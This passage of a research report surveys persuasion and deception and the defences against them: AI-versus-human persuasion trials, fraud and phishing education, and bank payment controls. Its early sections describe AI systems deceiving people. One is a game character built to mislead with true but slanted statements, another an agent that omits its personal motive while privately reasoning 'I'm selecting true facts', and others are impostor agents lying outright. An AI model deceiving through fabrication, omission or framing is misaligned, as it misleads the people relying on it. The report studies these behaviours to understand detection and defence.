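The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the coaching experiment alone, where the AI did slightly better than its average in the other rows. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

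For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, see which of their own conversations had changed people's minds, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

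Slowing the AI down and shortening its answers made much more difference. Normally it answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

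Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI is more persuasive because it can fit more factual claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The restriction also took about 12 points each off people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the chat.

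The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The 54% increase after coaching was about 1.6 extra claims, so the debaters must have gone from around three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully or did something else that the count doesn't capture. The restriction also changed both the length of messages and the delay between them, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. People might also have done better with software that let them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

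In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence. This is a large advantage, although the stakes were small and canvassers may be more used to talking than typing.

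Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026 the researchers again asked people from the first three experiments for their views, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A long con would therefore need to get the money before the effect wears off, or keep the conversation going, which an AI system can do cheaply.

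### Whether faster argument is deception

An AI system that persuades people with more facts has not necessarily deceived them. The AI was instructed to provide information, and the proposals concerned public policy, where changing one's mind need not be an error. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. This report's definition requires an exploit to lead a judgment to a chosen error, and these experiments were not designed to produce errors.

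People were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. If this holds more widely, a persuader who runs out of true facts can invent more without losing the listener's trust.

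This evidence is weaker than the comparison between AI and people, because nobody randomly varied how accurate the claims were. Hackenburg and colleagues also cannot say why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and only this explanation would make volume itself an exploit. It would be a form of attribute substitution, as in the flushtration count, because it is easier to notice that somebody has given many reasons than to check whether they are true.

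The experiments made little use of automated search. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that AI systems might out-persuade people partly by producing many possible replies and sending the most persuasive one. The experiments instead relied on prompting AI systems with strategies that earlier research had found effective. The transcripts now make a more thorough search possible, but the UK AI Security Institute does not allow most of them to be shared, partly because records of which conversations changed people's minds could be used to train more persuasive models.

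### Misleading people with true statements

A deceiver can mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception by language models into fabrication, omission and *pragmatic distortion*, which means using framing, emphasis or implication to mislead someone with technically true statements. It finds that current tests of AI deception overwhelmingly focus on fabrication.

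A computer-game character shows what such tests can miss. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe a character that Starace and Soule had built to deceive players. The software works out from a player's behaviour what the player is trying to achieve. The character then gives advice that sounds helpful but serves a different goal. In 95.8% of its successful deceptions, it used true statements and slanted framing instead of falsehoods. (Starace and colleagues call this misdirection, in a narrower sense than magicians do.)

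Across 36 types of player, the character shifted behaviour by 7.3 percentage points. The shift was 15.1 points for players who mainly wanted to explore, even though they were the least inclined to follow the character's suggestions. The players were AI agents with assigned personalities, so the experiment does not show that people would fall for the same advice. The designers also built the character to mislead, so its high share of true statements shows how it misled players but is little evidence of how often AI systems mislead people without being asked to.

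Other AI systems have been selective about which true things they say, for milder reasons. *Trilemma* (2026) tests how AI agents balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done. In one case, an agent had to explain to colleagues why it wanted a certain piece of work. It gave true reasons but left out the personal one, and wrote in its private reasoning, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." Many people would excuse this as tact, but a dishonest adviser could use the same method to hide a conflict of interest.

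Starace and colleagues conclude that fact-checking would miss nearly all of their character's deceptions, because each statement passes when checked on its own. A magician's recap that puts two real events in the wrong order would pass the same check. To catch such deception, a listener would have to ask what the speaker has left out or rearranged, which takes more knowledge than checking what he has said.

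AI systems sometimes deceive by making false statements. *Lies We Can See* (2026) studied a game in which AI agents complete tasks together while an impostor among them tries to avoid discovery. Evasive wording and concealment made up 1% or less of the most successful impostors' deceptive behaviour. Some did well by pretending to work in front of witnesses, much as a magician pretends to pass a coin. Others lied outright in meetings, often by accusing another player. Players in such a game expect one another to lie and may have little way to check claims, so a false accusation is less risky for them than a false statement would be for an adviser whose claims people can look up.

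## Whether warnings and training protect people

An obvious defence against deception is to tell people about it. This can range from a sentence or two before a performance to employer training programmes that last for years. Researchers have found that both protect people less than most would expect.

### Telling the audience it is a trick

In 1980 Benassi and colleagues had a magician perform seemingly psychic feats for students, telling some that he was a psychic and others that he was a magician. According to *Conjuring cognition*, a review of the use of magic in education, about a third of those told he was a magician still decided that he was psychic. *Magic Performances* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than half of the students in each group considered psychic explanations. The figures may differ because a person can consider an explanation without accepting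 it.

The way a performer is described can affect how people explain a weak act. In *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* (2015), students gave more psychic explanations if they had read that the performer was a psychic. He did only one trick, and few students found it convincing as a paranormal event.

Lesaffre and colleagues therefore made the act stronger. In two of their three classroom experiments, a magician named the colours that volunteers had secretly chosen on a die. He then pretended to contact a dead relative of another volunteer. This volunteer was an accomplice, who acted more and more emotional. Half of the students had read that the performer was a psychic, and half that he was a magician using deception. Across the three experiments, the label made no detectable difference to how the 261 students explained what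 they saw. Ninety-six of them rated both the psychic and the conjuring explanation above the midpoint of the scale.

However, before the students read the written disclaimer, the experimenter had told them all that researchers at the university had found a man who passed most of their preliminary tests of psychic ability. The experiments may show only that a paragraph in a booklet does not outweigh a lecturer's endorsement and a tearful volunteer.

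Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Experiencing misinformation*, tested a more informative warning with much the same act and introduction. Their audience was about 225 prospective students at a university open day. One group received no warning. Another read that the performer was a professional magician with no psychic ability. A third also read that he would use accomplices, cold reading and an electronic die.

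On a seven-point scale, the general warning lowered agreement with the psychic explanation by about half a point, a difference that could be due to chance. Revealing the method lowered it by about 1.2 points. The performance also raised belief in psychic phenomena in general by about 0.3 points among students who had no warning, and by about half as much among those who had the general warning, though the latter rise was just short of statistical significance. It did not significantly raise belief among those who knew the method.

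Kuhn and colleagues suggest that people who hear only that an act is a trick keep both trickery and psychic ability in mind as explanations. If they cannot see how a trick could reveal the name of a dead father, that detail counts in favour of the psychic explanation. Knowing about the accomplice explains how the performer got the name.

In a second experiment, Kuhn and colleagues explained the method to 125 students after the performance. Belief in psychic phenomena fell, and it was still lower a week later among the 78 who answered again. The students had first rated their belief after the performance, so the fall might only have reversed an increase caused by the performance. But belief fell about as much among students who had known the method beforehand, whom the performance should hardly have affected. Some students may also have given the sceptical answers they thought their lecturers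 wanted.

The embarrassment of being wrong may help teach people that they can be fooled. Morris (1980), in *Believing in ESP*, recalls that as a teenager he tried to convince people that a poltergeist story in the newspaper was true, until the boy behind it confessed. He credits the experience with teaching him that he could be fooled.

General warnings seem to work better against plain statements than against dramatic demonstrations. People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz found in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* that this effect more than doubled when experimenters left out their usual warning that some statements would be false. Warnings also partly protect people against retracted news, such as a report that the victims of a minibus accident were elderly. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued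 influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on retracted information, but still relied on it somewhat, after a detailed warning that such information continues to affect reasoning.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

The psychic experiments cannot show whether a warning improves judgment or just makes people more suspicious. None of them included a real psychic, so someone who rejected every claim would never have been fooled. Telling the two apart requires a test that also includes honest cases.

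Suppose people consider 100 frauds and 100 honest offers. A *hit* is a fraud they reject, and a *false alarm* is an honest offer they reject. The figures below are made up.

| | Frauds rejected (hits) | Honest offers rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 31 |
| After training that makes people more suspicious | 69 | 50 |
| After training that improves their judgment | 69 | 31 |

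A test with only frauds would give both kinds of training the same score. Psychologists separate them with a measure called *d′* (pronounced "d prime"),

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Here *d′* is 0.5 before training. It is still 0.5 for the people who became more suspicious, but rises to 1.0 for those whose judgment improved.

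Practice can produce suspicion as well as skill, as it apparently did in the experienced magicians who doubted a real coin transfer.

### Lessons about investment fraud

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson described five techniques of investment fraud: promises of huge returns, a show of expertise, claims that many others have invested, urgency, and small gifts that create a sense of obligation. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a legitimate one.

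Half of those who had received a lesson were assigned a reminder three months later, in whichever format they had not yet seen. At six months, everyone rated offers again, including some new ones.

| | Willingness to invest in frauds | Willingness to invest in legitimate offers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away: no lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Straight away: text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Straight away: video | 3.21 | 4.80 |
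| Six months later: no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months later: one lesson | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months later: lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, the lessons mostly improved judgment. Willingness to invest fell by more than two points for the frauds, while for the legitimate offer it fell by 0.6 points after the text and 0.3 after the video. But the test was fairly easy, because people had just read or watched a description of the techniques used in the fraudulent offers. They also had no money at stake.

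Six months later, a single lesson without a reminder had no detectable effect. A lesson with a reminder still reduced willingness to invest in the frauds by about half a point and did not significantly change willingness to invest in the legitimate offers. Even people who had received a reminder still preferred the frauds to the legitimate offers. Their judgment had improved somewhat, but fraudsters, unlike honest brokers, can promise whatever people want to hear.

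The reminder helped mainly people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. Six months later, among the third of participants with the lowest cognitive test scores, those who had only read the text thought losing money in the frauds was *less* likely than those who had received no lesson did. This was one of several subgroup comparisons and the result may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that a leaflet protects the people who most need protection.

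Past victims may be easier to help. Burke and colleagues describe an experiment in which Scheibe and colleagues (2014) telephoned past fraud victims and warned them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, these people were more resistant to telemarketing schemes, especially the one they had been warned about. That is a much shorter test than six months, and people who have lost money may listen more carefully than most.

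Fraud education need not make people afraid of honest business. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, gave anti-fraud lessons to owners of very small businesses in Nigeria and found that timely lessons increased their trust in digital financial services. This is evidence that the lessons did not make the owners more suspicious in general, but it does not show that their judgment improved, since greater trust could also help a swindler.

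### Phishing training at work

*Phishing* emails imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated ones and show a training page to anybody who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomized trial of this training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated email in each of eight months in 2023, drawn from a set of ten. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

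On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change in vacation policy. Training made little difference to how people responded to the vacation email, which fooled 31% of the control group and 30% to 32% of each trained group. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

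The effect is small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were completed. In earlier laboratory studies, which found larger benefits, volunteers might spend 15 minutes on the material. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better, since employees who had taken it recently were about as likely to click as those who had taken it long ago.

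Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had seen one but not finished it. Those who finished may just have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. But completing a static page only meant reaching a button at the end, while an interactive session required an answer to every question, so the people who completed one may have been unusually conscientious.

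Another large trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found no benefit. It followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and offered half of them voluntary training. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more simulated phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training could make employees overconfident. Delaying training until they were less busy worked as well as training them immediately, and rewards did not help. Ho and colleagues point out that trained employees in that trial did no better than those who only received emails warning of the consequences of failing again. The benefit of training may therefore come mostly from the reminder that phishing exists.

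Proofpoint, whose training platform UC San Diego Health used, argues that the hospital's results were predictable from research on learning. It sells such training, so it has an interest in blaming the way employers deliver it. Still, most people in the trial closed the page within seconds, so the results are weak evidence about what they would have learned from reading it.

Ho and colleagues measured clicks on simulated phishing but not whether employees ignored more genuine emails. Even the small improvement they found might therefore come from greater suspicion of all emails. Suppose an employee receives 500 genuine emails with links for every phishing email. If training made her ignore an extra 1.7% of both, she would ignore 500 more genuine emails for each phishing link she avoided. The experts in Dawkins and Haney's *Beyond the Click* also stress that phishing training needs meaningful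 measures of effectiveness.

### Which exploits knowledge can defeat

Knowledge helps most when it tells people what to look for and the evidence is available to them. When a magician made a cigarette vanish by dropping it, viewers who knew what kind of trick to expect were more likely to see it fall. Someone who knows about the magician's choice, in which the magician decides what a selection means after it is made, can ask before touching a card whether that card will be kept or removed. An investor who knows that swindlers pay out small sums early can stop treating a successful withdrawal as proof that the investment is real.

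Knowing how a trick works helps people much less when they cannot get the evidence they need to detect it, as with Madoff's forged records or a hollow shell that looks like a solid ball.

Swindlers can also adapt to what people learn. A lesson about extravagant returns would not have made Madoff's steady, moderate profits look suspicious, and romance-baiting scammers don't mention an investment until the victim trusts them. Swindlers who avoid the familiar warning signs may be less effective, though, because promises of quick riches and pressure to hurry help persuade victims. A lesson that forces swindlers to use weaker methods may do some good even if nobody consciously applies it.

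People may also fail to use what they know. Employees who click on a phishing link have usually heard of phishing, but they are busy when the email arrives. People also forget what they were taught. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes fell back to their pre-training level within four or five months. Some banks show warnings at the moment of payment, which at least do not rely on the customer's memory.

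### When a small effect is worth having

Defenders of training reply that even a small average effect can be worthwhile if the training costs very little. In a press release from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, Burke emphasizes that the fraud lessons were short and could easily reach many people. (FINRA's education foundation helped to pay for the experiment, and two of the researchers worked there.)

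The argument is reasonable for investment fraud, because the lessons would not have to work very well to be worth the time. Burke and colleagues cite an estimate that financial fraud costs Americans about $50 billion a year, or roughly $190 per adult. A lesson and a reminder take about six minutes, worth $2 to somebody who values an hour at $20, so they would pay for themselves if they reduced the average person's annual losses by about 1%. However, we don't know how much money a half-point change on a scale of willingness would save, and investment fraud is only part of the total.

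The argument is weaker for phishing. A person who avoids an investment fraud keeps their savings whatever anyone else does, but a phishing attacker may need only one employee to click. Suppose an attacker emails 20 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training lowers each employee's chance by 1.7 percentage points, the chance of at least one click is still 82%.

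Ho and colleagues think an organization with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on technical measures. A password manager, for example, can fill in a password only on the correct website, so it can withhold the password from a fake site even when the employee believes the email.

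## Delays, independent checks and intervention

A password manager can protect an employee who believes a fake email. Banks, police forces and companies have built similar defences around payments, and these can stop a theft while the victim still trusts the thief. Most of them block only the transfer, not the weeks of friendly messages or the faked profits that lead to it.

### Name checks, warnings and holds

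In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, a criminal persuades the victim to send a bank transfer. The customer has logged in with the right password and approved the payment, so it passes the usual security checks. Most British transfers go through Faster Payments, which delivers money almost at once, so the bank has little time to intervene.

Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. It interrupts a fraud at the moment of payment, and is most useful when the thief poses as a particular person, such as a builder whose invoice has a new account number. It is less useful in romance-baiting, because the scammer can say that the account belongs to an agent of the investment site, or can have the victim send the money first to the victim's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, so the names match.

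Banks also show warnings before risky payments, and some have specialist staff who talk to the customer. Bank staff call this "breaking the spell". A scammer can prepare the victim for this conversation by telling him to say the money is for building work, or by warning him that banks always try to keep customers away from good investments. The bank then learns little from questioning the victim, because the scammer has supplied the answers, as Madoff supplied the documents his examiners read.

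Since October 2024, British law has let a bank that reasonably suspects fraud delay a payment by up to 72 hours longer than usual while it investigates, whatever the victim says. Delay alone may not be enough. The marks Maurer described spent days or weeks at home before the final bet and, according to the con men, still came back. A hold is more likely to help if somebody uses the time to find evidence outside the scammer's control, such as another victim's complaint about the same account.

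Holds also catch legitimate payments. In the year after October 2024, APP fraud made up about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments. If a bank's software flagged 80% of the fraudulent money and 0.1% of the legitimate money, it would hold about £93 of fraud and £1,000 of legitimate payments out of each £1 million, or about £11 of legitimate money for every £1 of fraud. Most customers whose legitimate payments were held would lose a day or two, but somebody completing a house purchase could lose much more.

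British banks introduced or strengthened many of these controls at the same time, so nobody knows how much each one contributes. The £116 figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. One firm told the evaluators that it had added new fraud-detection software, holds, clearer name checks, more warnings and customer education, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast. Even if the firm's forecast was accurate, any of the five changes could explain the result.

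### Making banks pay for the losses

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who was not cautious enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to resist the scam.

Having to refund victims gives firms a reason to prevent thefts. The change was greatest for the receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing before. They now have a reason to look for *mule accounts*, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on, and they can close these accounts without having to persuade the victim.

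Frontier Economics estimates that the value of APP fraud was 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Fraud rates fell by 52% to 94% at the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size, and by at most 23% at the five that had received the least. We would expect this pattern if the rule was responsible, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose.

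The fall may have other explanations. Firms with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more ordinary rates in the next, whatever they do. In October 2024, the new power to hold payments also took effect and Confirmation of Payee spread to more firms. The evaluators point out that the largest banks had used name checks since 2020, and these covered around 90% of transactions, so most of the checks' benefit had probably come earlier. The evaluators had no comparison group, since the rule applied to every firm at once, and they don't claim to know how much of the fall the rule caused.

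The estimate also leaves out many long cons. To compare the two periods fairly, the evaluators counted only frauds that victims reported within six months. Investment scams may take an average of 18 months to report, based on 594 cases from a firm that represents victims. The 21% fall is therefore mainly evidence about frauds that people discover quickly.

The evaluators' cost estimates show how much depends on frauds that are hard to count:

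| Effect of the policies | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in APP fraud measured so far | +73 |
| Payment firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit from these two items | +17 to +29 |
| Similar fall in frauds not yet reported, if it occurs | +18 |
| Growth in international APP fraud, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit with all four items | −4 to +8 |

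The table leaves out another £39 million a year in higher refunds, because a refund moves a loss from the victim to the banks without reducing it. It also assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. The evaluators think it would have grown, which would make the true benefit larger. But they did not estimate the cost of delays to honest payments, which the regulator had expected to be £6 million to £25 million a year. They found no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less.

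The share of stolen money that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure of 88% for the first 18 months, or £316 million, because it leaves out claims the rule does not cover. The share refunded also depended on the bank, ranging from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, though some of that difference comes from how firms keep their records.

### Carelessness and displacement

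Economists have long worried that people take more risks when somebody else will bear the loss. Customers who expect a refund may ignore warnings they would otherwise heed. The Payment Systems Regulator sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious, and firms have rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer was careless.

However, the rejection rate is a poor measure of carelessness. Firms told the evaluators that the standard of caution is hard to apply even when they believe a customer fell short of it. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims while others never used it, a gap too wide to come from their customers' behaviour alone. The refund rule is also unlikely to have made many people careless so far, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about it. Carelessness could increase as more people learn of the rule.

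A dishonest customer could also invent a scam to collect a refund. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, though a few suspect more cases than they can prove.

The evidence that fraud has moved elsewhere is stronger. After several stable years, losses from international APP fraud, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. APP fraud through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. The growth in cryptocurrency fraud began in 2023, before the rule, and may mostly reflect the spread of cryptocurrency. But most people the evaluators interviewed believed that fraudsters were changing their methods to avoid the new controls.

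The rule generally doesn't cover payments to a cryptocurrency exchange or to the victim's own account elsewhere. Romance-baiting scammers often ask for such payments, so their victims may lose more than most and still have no right to a refund.

### Freezing a victim's account

Some victims keep sending money after their bank, their family and the police have all told them it is a fraud. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on July 1, 2025, lets police order banks to block such a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and use of credit. Like a hold, the order interrupts the fraud at the payment stage, but it covers the person's accounts and can last for months.

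The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that an order lasts 30 days and that police can renew it up to five times. Sun Xueling, the minister who presented the law, told parliament about a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover. Victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of reported scams, so stronger passwords would not have helped them. According to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025), police consider whether the person has sent money to the scammer and is still in contact.

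The police have rarely used the power. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, counts 12 orders by February 15, 2026. Nine were still in effect. Police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk, and two had ended after reaching the limit of five extensions. The ministry does not say whether those two people then sent more money, or estimate how much money the orders saved.

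Scam losses in Singapore fell from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). Twelve orders cannot account for much of that drop, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits several other measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta and faster action against scam websites.

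An order is a serious intrusion on someone who has committed no crime. The person has to ask the police for access to money to live on. Ten of the 12 did, and the police approved their requests. Banks said that milder restrictions, such as a spending limit, would need major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritise those changes. A person can appeal, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force* explains that the order stays active during the appeal and that the police commissioner's decision is final.

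In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the passer-by should only warn him. The people under Singapore's orders had heard the warnings and rejected them, which seems to count against the law. But Mill made an exception for people too excited or absorbed to reflect. Defenders of the law can argue that the victim of an ongoing romance scam is in that state, and that the scammer put him there on purpose.

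The argument is strongest when the police have independent evidence of fraud, such as other victims' payments to the same account. If their only evidence is a relationship that looks unwise, they may be stopping a competent adult from spending his own money. The small number of orders suggests that police have kept to the clearest cases, but it also means the law protects very few people.

### Calling people during a fraud

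The FBI tries to reach victims while they still have money left. In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, agents look for people who are paying into cryptocurrency investment frauds and tell them they are being defrauded. According to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*, agents find victims through social media and public information about cryptocurrency transactions, then phone them. Payments on most cryptocurrency networks are public, so one victim's complaint can presumably lead agents to others who paid the same account.

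The calls interrupt the long con after the convincer and before the last large payment. Julia MacBeth, an FBI supervisor, told reporters that agents were "trying to disrupt everything that they believe is true".

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says that agents notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and that 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. Lehigh Valley Press' *FBI takes action to thwart crypto scams* (2025) gives a similar share, 76% of more than 4,300 people, for roughly the first year of the notification operation. Victims who were unaware of the fraud had little reason to look for help, so a hotline that waits for calls would have missed most of the people notified.

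The FBI estimates that the 2025 notifications saved victims $225,871,319, or about $60,000 each, but does not explain how it calculated the total. The savings depend on what each victim would have paid if nobody had called. The FBI's examples include a woman who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000 and a man who was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account. If the estimate adds up such planned payments, it may be too high, since some victims would have discovered the fraud in time or failed to raise the money. It could also be too low for victims who would have kept paying beyond the planned sum.

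A call does not always end the fraud. Sullivan, in *Operation Level Up*, notes that some victims keep dealing with scammers even after reporting them. Since agents cannot call everybody on the same day, the FBI could get better evidence by choosing the order at random. It could then compare what people paid after an early call with what similar people paid while they waited. Deliberately delaying calls for this comparison would be hard to defend, but some victims have to wait anyway.

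The calls also resemble a common fraud in which a stranger claims to be from the government and gives the victim alarming news about their money. The FBI received 32,424 complaints about government impersonation in 2025, and it has warned people about scammers posing as its own complaint centre. A careful person should therefore hang up on the agent and call the local FBI office on a number they have looked up themselves.

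Even by the FBI's own figure, the savings equal only about 3% of the $7.2 billion that people reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. That is still a lot of money for an operation that telephones people one by one. Agents also referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention that year.

### Stopping money after it has left

When a victim discovers the fraud quickly, banks may still be able to freeze the money in the thief's account. An FBI team that asks banks to do this handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and got $679 million frozen, or 58% of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take.

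British banks, by contrast, recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund. The FBI's higher figure does not mean that its methods are better, because its team took up fewer than one in 250 of the complaints the FBI received, and these may have been the ones where the theft was reported in time. Money frozen in an account also may not have gone back to its owner.

Freezing an account after one fraud can protect the next victim. In March 2025, the team had a bank account frozen after an older person in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to it for a property purchase. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and asked the Oregon bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent. The Oregon bank recalled the money. The city office didn't have to recognize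 the emails as fraudulent, because the warning came from a bank that the thieves had not deceived.

### Calling back on a known number

The Oregon fraud was a *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as a boss, supplier or lawyer and asks for a payment. Companies reported more than $3 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025. Many companies use a call-back procedure to check unusual requests before they pay.

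When an employee receives a request for a large payment or a change to a supplier's bank details, he does not reply to the message. He calls the sender on a number the company already has on record, not one given in the message, and asks the person to confirm the amount and the account. A second employee then approves the payment. An auditor looks up a bank's address himself for the same reason, which is that a fraudster could have supplied false contact details. The procedure interrupts the fraud after the employee has believed the story but before the company pays.

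The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in early 2024 because an employee checked a suspicious request only through a video call that the criminals controlled. The employee, a finance worker in Hong Kong, had received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. He suspected phishing, but his doubts went away when he joined the call and saw and heard the financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a *deepfake*, an imitation that the criminals had made with AI from recordings of the real people. He made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only when he later contacted the head office.

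He was right to be suspicious, and until recently a video call was a reasonable way to settle such doubts, because faking one convincing face was difficult and faking a whole meeting would have seemed absurd. But the people who sent the message had also arranged the call, so the familiar faces all came from the same source, like the calm customers in Maurer's betting room. If he had phoned the financial officer on the number in the company directory, the quality of the deepfakes would not have mattered.

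A thief can get around a call-back by first writing to say that the supplier has a new telephone number, then asking for money a month later. The company therefore has to confirm changes of contact details through the old ones. Criminals can also take over a person's phone number, and a dishonest employee at the other end can confirm a false request. The evidence for call-backs comes from cases like Arup's rather than from trials, so it is unclear how many frauds they stop or how often busy employees skip them.

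Making the call compulsory probably helps. Thompson's victims gave up their watches partly because refusing felt rude, and an employee who questions a senior manager's identity faces the same difficulty with more to lose. If every large request requires a call, the employee can make it without accusing anyone.

### What loss totals measure

National totals are an unreliable test of whether these defences reduce losses. In the United States, some figures for 2025 show an improvement and others do not.

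People and businesses reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 26% more than the year before. About 85% of the total came from fraud, and the rest came from other crimes, such as data breaches and ransomware (software that blocks a computer until its owner pays). The total includes almost $1.6 billion from complaints outside the United States but excludes unreported losses.

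A Gallup survey estimated scam losses at $68 billion, more than three times as much. A survey can include people who never went to the authorities, but it doesn't cover companies' losses. Javelin Strategy & Research, which surveys Americans about identity fraud every year, reported that scam losses had fallen by 45%. Javelin has treated scams as a kind of identity fraud in which the criminal gets personal information by dealing with the victim directly. Somebody who willingly sends his savings to a fake investment site might count as a scam victim in one survey and not in the other.

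| Figure for 2025 | What it covers | What could change it without any change in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| FBI: $20.9 billion, up 26% | Reported losses from internet crime | More victims reporting |
| Gallup: $68 billion | Scam losses estimated from a survey, reported or not | A few people in the sample with very large losses |
| Javelin: down 45% | Scam losses within a survey of identity fraud | Where the survey draws the line between scams and other fraud |

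A small change in the share of losses that victims report can greatly change the reported total. If victims reported a fifth of their losses one year and a quarter the next, the total would rise by 25%, almost as much as the FBI's total rose, even if fraud had not increased. A campaign that encouraged people to come forward could therefore look like a failure.

Surveys measure rare, large losses poorly. Among people aged 60 and over who complained to the FBI, about 6% had lost more than $100,000. In a survey of 10,000 US adults, each respondent would represent about 27,000 people, so one person who lost $500,000 would add $13.5 billion to the national estimate. If the next year's sample included no such person, the estimate would fall sharply even if actual losses had not changed.

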